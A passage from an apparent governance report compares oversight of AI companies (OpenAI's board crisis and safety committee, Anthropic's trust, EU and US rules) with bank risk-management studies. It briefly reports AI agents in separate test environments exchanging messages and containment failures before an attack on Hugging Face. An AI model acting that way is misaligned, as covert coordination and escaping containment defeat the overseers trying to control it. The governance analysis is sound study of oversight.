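A central body can slow everyone down. At one finance company in the Hadley interviews, simple approvals were nearly instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. At one health care organisation, full approval could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Seven of the 17 interviewees described a view that governance loses money because it slows or complicates development. A long review may be justified for a tool that affects patients, but if minor changes take as long to approve as major ones, teams will try to avoid the process.

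AI companies have also shortened reviews to fit the launch date. Before OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some testers had only a few days for safety checks that had previously taken much longer, according to a Financial Times report cited by Storyboard18. Requiring a review means little if it ends on the launch date regardless of what it has found.

OpenAI had handled a tight schedule more sensibly before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. According to the Sun Journal, a company representative told reporters that executives had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. Staff also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in advance, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is the company's own account, but the fallback plan was a good idea because it made acting on a bad result cheaper. In the earlier example, executives had no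 financial reason to spend $25 million in launch week to repair a $20 million defect. If launching an older version instead costs $8 million, they have a good reason to listen to the safety group.

A group with too many requests to review can fall into the habit of approving nearly all of them, because it has no time to find reasons to refuse. Suppose six reviewers each have 60 working days in a quarter, and the group receives 200 requests. If they divide their 360 reviewer-days equally, each request gets 1.8 days, which is too much for a change to a menu and far too little for a new model.

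Sorting requests by risk helps reserve time for the most serious ones. Automated tests could handle 170 minor requests with 0.2 days of human attention each. Another 24 could get four days each, and the six most serious 35 days each. That uses 34 + 96 + 210 = 340 days and leaves 20 for checking whether the sorting was right. The Decoder describes a similar combination in OpenAI's 2025 framework, in which in-depth reviews supplement automated tests that keep up with frequent model updates.

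The people who want a quick approval shouldn't be the only ones who decide how risky their project is. In the example, the group can use its remaining 20 days to give a full four-day review to five of the 170 minor requests, chosen at random. If teams mislabel ten serious requests as minor each quarter, the group has a 26% chance of catching at least one in any quarter and about a 71% chance over a year. These odds are modest, but they give product managers some reason to describe their projects honestly. If the group finds a mislabeled request, it can review all of that team's recent requests.

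Teams can also stay below the threshold for a full review by dividing a project. Suppose the company requires a full review when a model's score on a hacking test rises by more than 5% over the previous version. Ten updates of 4% each would raise the score by 48% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48) without triggering one. This can happen even if nobody means to evade the rule, since engineers often release improvements in small steps. The company can prevent it by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review. The second update would then trigger a review, because two 4% rises compound to about 8.2%.

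Other divisions are harder to measure. One team might ask to give a model access to email, a second to let it make payments, and a third to let it run unsupervised overnight. Each request could be reasonable by itself, but together they would let the model spend money for hours before anyone noticed a mistake. Reviewers should look at everything the model will be able to do after a change, including through permissions other teams obtained earlier. An enforced gate can help by keeping those permissions in one record, so the third team's request appears beside the first two.

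## Formal authority, reporting lines and their limits

A release gate can enforce a refusal only if someone has the right to refuse. Companies grant such rights in charters, policies and contracts. These rights matter most when a governance body's advice is expensive to follow, since executives don't need a rule to accept advice they like. Any of them can also lose its effect without a change in wording.

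### Written powers and how companies empty them

A governance body with the power to block decisions can prevent a launch that executives want. However, the company can make that power ineffective by narrowing what counts as a decision. If the body can block only public releases, for example, it has no say over a trial that the company calls a test.

Voting rules can also weaken a committee's formal authority. Suppose a five-member committee reviews a dangerous model, and each member independently has a 70% chance of recognising the danger. If it takes four votes to stop a launch, the committee stops it 53% of the time. If it takes four votes to approve a launch, two objections are enough to block it, and the committee stops it 97% of the time. But the second rule also blocks more safe launches. If each member has a 20% chance of objecting to a safe model, the committee blocks 26% of safe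 launches, compared with less than 1% under the first rule.

Managers choose most of what an oversight body reads, so a right to demand documents and question staff lets the body look beyond that selection. Managers can comply with a request and still frustrate it by answering late or burying the important finding in a long report. The right also doesn't help with problems that nobody has recognised. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. A committee that had asked in June for reports of serious incidents might well have received nothing about the messages.

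A governance body that commissions its own tests can choose its own questions instead of relying on those executives choose, provided it can get access to the model and use what it finds. None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in December 2025 included a promise that outside evaluators could write their reports without interference. OpenAI has since begun to let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement's value will depend largely on who has the final say when OpenAI and an evaluator disagree about whether to publish something.

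A governance body with its own budget can hire people without asking the executives it oversees. But if the company renews that budget every year, the body has to consider how each decision will affect the next renewal. Meta reduced this pressure on its Oversight Board by putting several years' funding into a trust in advance. At an AI company, a safety group with millions to spend may still be unable to run its test before the launch if executives control the computers and the specialists' time.

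When a safety group can report to the board without executive clearance, directors get bad news in the group's own words. This achieves little if executives also sit on the body that receives the report. In May 2024, OpenAI announced its first Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he would have been among the recipients of any complaint that staff brought to the committee about him.

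Protection from dismissal lets people object without risking their jobs. It usually forbids dismissal only for particular reasons, so a company can get around it by giving a different reason. The company can also leave people in their jobs and move their work elsewhere.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Outsiders often can't tell why someone was really dismissed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the company's explanation, which was that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni believed OpenAI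 had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintained that they had stayed within their mandates while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

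OpenAI has released few details, so either account could be right. Safety researchers handle material that a company may reasonably keep secret, so a company could also cite a confidentiality rule to dismiss almost any of them. The committee depends on these researchers for much of what it knows, but its published powers do not clearly cover their dismissal.

### The removal of Sam Altman

A board's greatest formal power over management is to replace the chief executive, and OpenAI's board used it on 17 November 2023. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the commercial company, and investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the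 company the same day.

A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion in removing Altman, although his conduct had not required it. In 2026, Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified for Elon Musk at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer considered it appropriate for a board to fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

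Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

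OpenAI's directors agreed to Altman's return, though nobody had overruled them, because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff while their former employees built the next models at Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that she had understood his return to be the best way to keep the company from falling apart.

Strategic contingencies theory would have predicted the result. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 specialists, and it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. Altman could bring back the specialists and keep Microsoft's support, while the company needed very little from its directors to get through the following week. Staff also had a financial reason to want him back, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

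The directors' poor preparation may also be to blame. They gave staff almost no reasons for removing Altman, told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement, and had no lasting successor ready. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it. More preparation would not have changed their legal authority, but they might have won, mainly because a successor whom staff and investors accepted would have made the company less dependent on Altman.

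The attempt to remove Altman did have some effect, since he returned without a seat on the board and regained it only in March 2024, after the law firm's review. But removing a chief executive is an extreme use of authority. Other people have much less to accept when a board postpones a launch, and few employees would resign over a three-week delay. A board may therefore have more real authority over releases than over who runs the company, at least while the delays are short.

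### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI's board gave the Safety and Security Committee authority to oversee how the company develops and releases models, and Altman left the committee. A year later, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI argued that it needed the restructuring to raise capital. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions for not opposing the restructuring.

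The committee's powers now rest largely on a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the same information as the board.

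The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A director can still argue that an early release serves the mission, for example because its revenue pays for safety research. The rule makes it harder for directors to openly defend a decision on financial grounds, but others can't use it to determine a director's motives.

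OpenAI must also notify the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Delaware requires notice of significant corporate governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company can therefore no longer materially weaken the committee without notifying state officials, as it could when only its own board's resolution defined the committee's authority.

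The committee has used its powers. At the 2026 trial, Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. Kolter said nobody pushed back. This is the clearest public evidence that a board committee at an AI company has changed release dates. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the models, the reasons or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee asked for anything the company found burdensome.

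Critics disagree about how much the restructuring protects OpenAI's mission. When it took effect, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony counts against the strongest version of that claim. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, discussed the result in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*. According to the episode's summary, the final arrangement goes a fair way towards protecting the mission.

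Not For Private Gain raises more specific objections. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions count as "safety and security". It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation of the incident.

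The memorandum gives the Foundation a way to make up for its lack of staff. The company must provide, without charge, the employees, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would press the company for resources also oversee the company. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and commercial success together.

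The attorneys general required a second director who serves only the Foundation. OpenAI met the condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, concludes that the company satisfied the minimum requirement but not its intent. Two other directors had joined both boards in July. According to Not For Private Gain, these two directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

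Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years and added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as a sign that it wants people who challenge prevailing assumptions. His technical knowledge should help the committee question the company's evidence. He also advises the US government's AI standards centre, but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI.

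When OpenAI explained in September how it had delayed and then cleared its Astra model, it referred repeatedly to its Preparedness Framework but never to the committee. The committee may have ordered the delays, approved them or only heard about them. The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, including in response to open defiance of the committee. But the staff and investors who defeated the old board in 2023 could resist that too.

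### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exerts its power more slowly, through a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors, so managers can't fill the Trust with allies. But the Trust cannot stop a release. A trustee who thinks next month's launch is dangerous can only request an outside review or try to persuade the directors, who don't have to follow the trustees' wishes.

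A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed when it announced the Trust in 2023. Critics objected that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority, which left outsiders unable to judge how secure the Trust was. Anthropic replied in effect that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. This is a reasonable precaution against a badly designed trust, but shareholders could also use it against a trust that worked as intended and made decisions they disliked.

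The Responsible Scaling Officer, by contrast, takes part in the decisions. Stelling and colleagues report that the 2025 version of the policy also made the officer responsible for ensuring that the work had sufficient resources. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone of that standing is hard to ignore, and much harder to dismiss than a risk manager hired from a bank. However, when he approves models he is reviewing work from his own side of the company, and as a co-founder he gains when the company does well.

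The board, the Trust and the employees who receive the Risk Reports can object to an assessment, but usually only after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. Unlike the officer, the Trust is independent and is not involved in daily decisions. Neither has had a public dispute with the company's leadership over a release, so it is uncertain how either would fare in one.

### Designing ethics boards and internal audit

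A company that wants an ethics board has to decide the board's duties, legal form, members, decision rules and resources. The board may advise on research priorities and partnerships, review releases or, as at Anthropic, elect directors. An internal board knows the company and gets information easily, but senior managers can remove its members or close it. An external board is better protected from such interference but takes longer to learn what is going on in the company.

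An external board can bind the company through a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does, or through rights attached to shares or written into the company's charter. In a serious dispute, a company that breaks a contract may only have to pay compensation, whereas a court can usually enforce rights that come from company law. OpenAI uses both methods. A contract gives the committee its approval right, and special shares give the Foundation control over directors.

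Existing ethics boards have 5 to 22 members. A larger board can handle more cases but has more trouble agreeing. Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. To protect a board's independence, a company should be able to remove members for misconduct but not for their decisions. The first appointments need particular care. Google closed an external AI council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, because of protests over two of its members.

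Members without binding powers can still resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Taser maker Axon resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning attracts attention but ends the members' access. The Axon board had only two official meetings a year, which would be far too few to review an AI company's releases.

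Gomez and colleagues compare options for who should conduct internal audits, what they should examine, how often, and with what access. An in-house team keeps secrets more easily, while an outside firm is less likely to depend on the executives. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. The company can limit leaks further by restricting how long auditors have access, or by having them work in a secure room.

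Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive and can delay launches, and their findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of decision rights and escalation procedures are cheaper and stay valid longer. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited only once a year would release about three between audits. A sensible compromise would be an annual audit of who can approve or override a release, with quicker checks of the safeguards before each major launch. This is a proposal, and Gomez and colleagues do not test whether such audits make AI companies safer.

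### What the frameworks promised in December 2025

Few companies had written such arrangements into their safety frameworks. The twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues examined scored between 7% (Cohere) and 49% (Anthropic) on governance, with a median of 20%. A company that copied the best provision from each competitor would have scored 75%. The gap between this combined score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but still have to invent much of the risk analysis.

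| Element | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75%, shared by six companies | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
| Advisory committee on risk | OpenAI, 90% | Next highest was 25% |
| Management risk committee | G42, 90% | Median was 0% |
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft, 75% | Nine scored 25% or less |
| Central risk function | Nvidia, 50% | All scored 25% or less |

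Most companies had explained how they decide whether to go ahead, but few had given anyone the job of arguing against going ahead. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on having people who can challenge management's decisions. OpenAI scored high for its Safety Advisory Group because it clearly described the group's advisory role, but the score doesn't measure how often leaders take the group's advice. The figures describe late 2025, and companies have revised their policies since.

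### What the law requires

The most detailed legal expectations come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused.

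Signatories to the code must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The code suggests a board committee for the first and an internal auditor or similar person for the last. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies may choose who provides the assurance, but the results must reach the board or an equivalent body.

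The code also suggests giving the monitoring role to a chief risk officer or similar executive, who should not also run research or product development. An executive in charge of both research and safety, such as the one OpenAI appointed in July 2026, would not fit that description. Signatories also commit to providing enough staff, money, information and computing power for a body to carry out its duties.

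California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives companies more discretion. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to carry it out, but they can choose which bodies to have. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

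The same law lets some employees raise concerns without going through their managers. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on catastrophic risks, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Companies may not retaliate against these employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with authority to investigate about a serious danger. The protection does not cover reports to independent evaluators, so it would be of little use to a researcher whose employer objected to contact with METR.

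New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Under both laws, companies mostly design their own internal oversight.

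A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. The coalition Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this with its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with the California and EU rules. The coalition says the document omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capabilities, as well as the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

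## What banks show about strong and weak risk functions

Rules calling for AI companies to appoint risk officers and committees are based on the assumption that these make companies safer. The best numerical evidence comes from banks. The United States has many banks in similar businesses, listed banks describe their boards and senior officers in public filings, and investors' losses can be measured from share prices every trading day. These banks also went through the same financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, which exposed risks that had been easy to overlook in good years.

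Even with this much data, researchers have to estimate a risk function's influence, because they can see how much risk a bank took but not how much it would have taken with a weaker risk function or none.

### An index for 72 banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They collected six measures of each company's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009, using annual reports and other filings.

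| Measure | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a CRO or equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company | 80.6% |
| The CRO is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The CRO is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | 30.7% |
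| The risk committee met more often than the average bank's that year | 43.9% |

The ratio of the CRO's pay to the chief executive's is a proxy for the CRO's power, on the theory that banks pay more to people whose opinions count. If a chief executive earns $4 million and the CRO earns $1.2 million, the ratio is 30%, close to the average. Ellul and Yerramilli call the ratio "CRO centrality", but it measures status rather than centrality as strategic contingencies theory defines it.

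Most of the pay figures are estimates. Banks had to publish the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. When the CRO was not among the five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth-highest-paid executive. If a bank had no CRO, they used the pay of its chief financial officer or another top executive. They argue that this makes weak risk functions look stronger than they were, so their results are conservative.

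They then combined the six measures into a Risk Management Index, using a statistical technique that gives the most weight to measures that tend to vary together. This meant they didn't have to decide how much a CRO's pay should count compared with a committee's meetings. The average index rose from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.73 in 2009. Only 40% of the banks had a CRO in 1994, but all of them did by 2008.

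### The link with tail risk

Banks make money by taking risks, so Ellul and Yerramilli thought a risk function's main job was to prevent very large losses. They measured *tail risk*, which is how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days. For each year, they averaged a bank's returns over the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 or 13 days. Across the sample, the average was a fall of 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index had lower tail risk the following year. Comparing different banks, after allowing for their size, profits, loans and other characteristics, an increase of one standard deviation in the index went with 5.4% lower tail risk. That increase is roughly the difference between an average bank and one stronger than 84% of the others. Comparing each bank with itself in other years, the same increase went with 13.2% lower tail risk. The average fall on a bad day would shrink from 4.7%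 to about 4.4% by the first estimate, or 4.1% by the second.

Banks with strong risk functions in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and higher share returns during the crisis. A score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. These banks also seemed to have held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the fact that the largest banks held disproportionately many of them. It is therefore unclear which decisions the risk functions changed.

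Outside the crisis years, banks with stronger risk functions had somewhat higher profits but no detectable difference in share returns. A chief executive who watches only the share price might therefore see no benefit from a strong risk function for a decade.

An index built from public filings also misses much of what gives a risk function influence. For example, it could not have distinguished Saxon from Anglo, the two British banks whose risk groups looked equal on paper but differed in the tools they made for their colleagues.

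### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at who the chief risk officer (CRO) reported to. They measured the share returns of 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. For 85 of the larger banks, they also had data on the CRO's reporting line and the risk committee's meetings. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% of their value on average.

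Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher over the period than otherwise similar banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives who want growth may give risk too little attention, and that a CRO who reports to one may not be heard.

These differences are very large, but they come from few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Two or three unusual banks in either group could account for much of the result. The researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured characteristic could explain both the reporting line and the returns. The differences did remain after they controlled for how far each bank's shares had fallen in the 1998 crisis, which followed Russia's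 default on its debt.

Other signs of status made less difference. The CRO sat on the executive board, the bank's top management group, at 49 of the 372 banks, but these banks' returns were no better than the others'. This weakens the case that a CRO's rank protects a bank, unless the protection comes from being able to reach the directors without going through the chief executive.

Merely having a risk committee didn't help either. Among the 85 banks, having one was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By these figures, a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Four meetings a year are unlikely to harm a bank, so a committee that seldom met was probably a sign of some other weakness.

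Financial expertise on the board may help less than one would expect. Banks whose directors had more experience in banking or insurance had lower returns in some of the tests, although Ellul and Yerramilli count such experience on the risk committee as a strength. Aebi and colleagues suspect that before the crisis, boards pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. Directors who understand finance can help a bank take such risks as well as avoid them.

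### Banks that had to add a committee or a CRO

In both of these studies, the banks had mostly chosen how to organise their own risk functions. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, looked for banks that had no choice. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, and the rules that followed it required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO. They had until 2015 to comply.

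The researchers first compared how risk changed over time in two groups of banks, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Of the 52 banks that stayed above the $10 billion threshold, 38 already had a risk committee when the law passed and 14 did not. All 52 experienced the same economic recovery and many of the same new regulations, so if committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen further at the 14 banks that had to add one. The table shows how much the banks' share prices typically varied from day to day, measured by the standard deviation of daily returns.

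| Banks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 that had to add a committee | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |
| 38 that already had one | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |

Risk fell in both groups, but it fell less at the banks that added a committee. The 0.4-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for the banks' other characteristics.

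The researchers made the same comparison for CROs, but only four banks had to appoint one. Compared with 19 banks that already had a CRO, risk at these four seemed to rise by nearly a quarter of a typical bank's level. This result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Share prices at the 19 banks had been more volatile during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. Four banks are too few to show whether requiring a CRO helps or harms.

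The other method, *regression discontinuity*, compares banks on either side of the legal threshold. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets is much like one with $9.5 billion, except that only the larger one must have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets and found no such drop. They couldn't repeat the test for CROs because only three suitable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

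They conclude that forcing a bank to have a risk committee does not make it less risky. But with so few banks, they could have missed a modest benefit. Their estimate for tail risk is compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 8% to a rise of roughly 24%, so it doesn't rule out a reduction as large as the smaller of Ellul and Yerramilli's estimates. In some tests, the estimated chance that a bank would default within a year, which averaged 0.6%, fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at the banks that had to add a committee.

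The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But the increase was no larger at banks that had to change their oversight than at other banks, so the number of mentions is a poor guide to the law's effects.

### Committees that banks formed voluntarily

Hines and Peters (2015), in *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, found no consistent evidence that financial institutions improved in the short term after choosing to form a risk committee between 1994 and 2008. They compared these institutions with others that did not form one, looking at changes in risk, the use of derivatives and profits. The result gives little support to the idea that required committees fail because banks never wanted them.

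The institutions that formed committees tended to have more debt, international business, recent mergers and larger, more independent boards. They also tended to have lower-quality financial reporting. Hines and Peters consider the results more consistent with a largely symbolic role, in which a committee helps an institution appear responsible. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict this, since an institution with poor financial reporting has more need to reassure outsiders. But an institution with heavy debts also has more need for real oversight, and a committee might take several years to change what a bank lends or trades.

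### Standing, presence and cautious banks

The four studies agree if what matters is a risk function's standing, meaning its rank, access to the board and level of activity, rather than its presence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They defined a CRO as an executive with "risk" in the job title, while Ellul and Yerramilli also counted, for example, a chief credit officer responsible for the whole company. By that broader definition every bank had a CRO by 2008, so from then on the index could distinguish between banks only by the CRO's rank and pay and the quality of the committee.

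Research on mortgages also supports the idea that standing matters. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, Benjamin Keys and colleagues found in 2009 that fewer borrowers defaulted at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Defaults are closer to a risk function's work than share prices are, because a risk manager can directly affect which loans a lender makes.

But cautious banks could produce the same pattern even if standing had no effect. If banks that have always been careful take fewer risks, and also pay their risk officers well and let them speak to the board, researchers who compare banks would find that strong risk functions go with low risk. A careless bank that had to add a committee by law would stay just as careless, so nothing would change. The evidence for standing comes mainly from arrangements that banks chose, while the clearest evidence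 against mere presence comes from one that a law imposed.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the 1998 crisis to test the explanation that banks build strong risk functions in response to danger. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade and improved them no more than the others did. This suggests that banks have lasting attitudes to risk that affect both their losses and their oversight.

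Other evidence counts against the cautious-bank explanation. Banks with strong risk functions do not seem especially cautious, since they had less capital to absorb losses, traded more derivatives, and paid their chief executives in ways that gave them more reason to take risks. The link with tail risk was also larger when each bank was compared with itself over time, which controls for any attitude that stays constant.

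That comparison can't rule out that a bank became more cautious, and so cut its risks and promoted its CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for a cause of change from outside the bank. Many banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, and the researchers used the average improvement at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's own. The predicted part of a bank's strength can't come from its own growing caution, and it was still associated with lower tail risk. However, the result was only weakly significant, and it assumes that nothing else, such as closer attention from regulators, made banks of one size safer than banks of another.

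The result from comparing each bank with itself is also fragile. In their *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli tried two slightly different versions of the index, one that kept the weights of the six measures fixed over time and one that added whether the CRO reported to the board. With either version, the link between the index and tail risk within a bank was no longer statistically significant. They also tested the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, and neither had a significant link with tail risk within banks over the whole period.

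The evidence that merely having a risk committee achieves little is therefore stronger than the evidence that raising a risk function's standing makes a bank safer. Three groups of researchers studied risk committees in different ways, and none found a clear benefit from simply having one. Standing probably has some effect, but none of these studies covered a large group of banks that were required to promote their CROs. The Dodd-Frank rules came closest to such a test, because they required the CRO to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but they forced only four of the banks studied to appoint a CRO.

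This uncertainty matters more to a regulator than to an investor. An investor who wants to avoid reckless banks can treat a well-paid CRO with access to the board as a good sign, whether the CRO restrains the bank or the bank was careful anyway. A regulator who might require every bank to promote its CRO needs to know whether the promotion itself would reduce risk.

### What carries over to AI companies

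Most reasons to expect a risk function to matter at a bank also apply to an AI company. Bank executives and traders can earn large rewards from risks that pay off for years before they cause a disaster. Outsiders struggle to tell skill from luck in the meantime, and lenders who expect a government rescue have little reason to restrain the bank. An AI company's staff gain from fast launches, and outsiders know much less than staff about an unreleased model. The incentive to ignore extreme risks may be even stronger at an AI company, because much of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company.

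The bank studies also suggest three things to check about an AI company's safety group: whether its head can reach the directors without going through the chief executive, how often the board committee meets, and whether the head ranks with the executives who run research and products. These are more informative than whether the group exists. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to the company's leadership. The bank evidence gives some reason to prefer a direct line to the board's Safety and Security Committee as well, but not a strong one, because the finding on reporting lines comes from only thirteen banks.

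Pay would be a poor measure of a risk officer's power at some AI companies. For example, Jared Kaplan had standing as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer largely because he was a co-founder. The Risk Management Index would also not have captured his stake in the launches he reviewed, because it does not measure a chief risk officer's independence.

The Dodd-Frank results are a warning for lawmakers. The EU's code of practice for AI suggests much the same bodies that the American rules required of banks, including a board committee and a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no clear benefit from requiring banks to have a risk committee, even though government examiners can check whether the committee does anything. A company under lighter supervision could more easily set up a committee and ignore it.

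The bank figures can't be used to predict that a one-standard-deviation improvement in an AI company's risk function would cut its risk by 5% or 13%, because nobody has a comparable measure of that risk. A listed bank's share price gives about 250 observations a year, including a dozen bad days. Shares in Google and Microsoft also move every day, but these companies have so many other businesses that a dangerous flaw in one model might hardly affect the price until it caused a catastrophe. Even a catastrophe might not affect the price much if the harm fell on outsiders.

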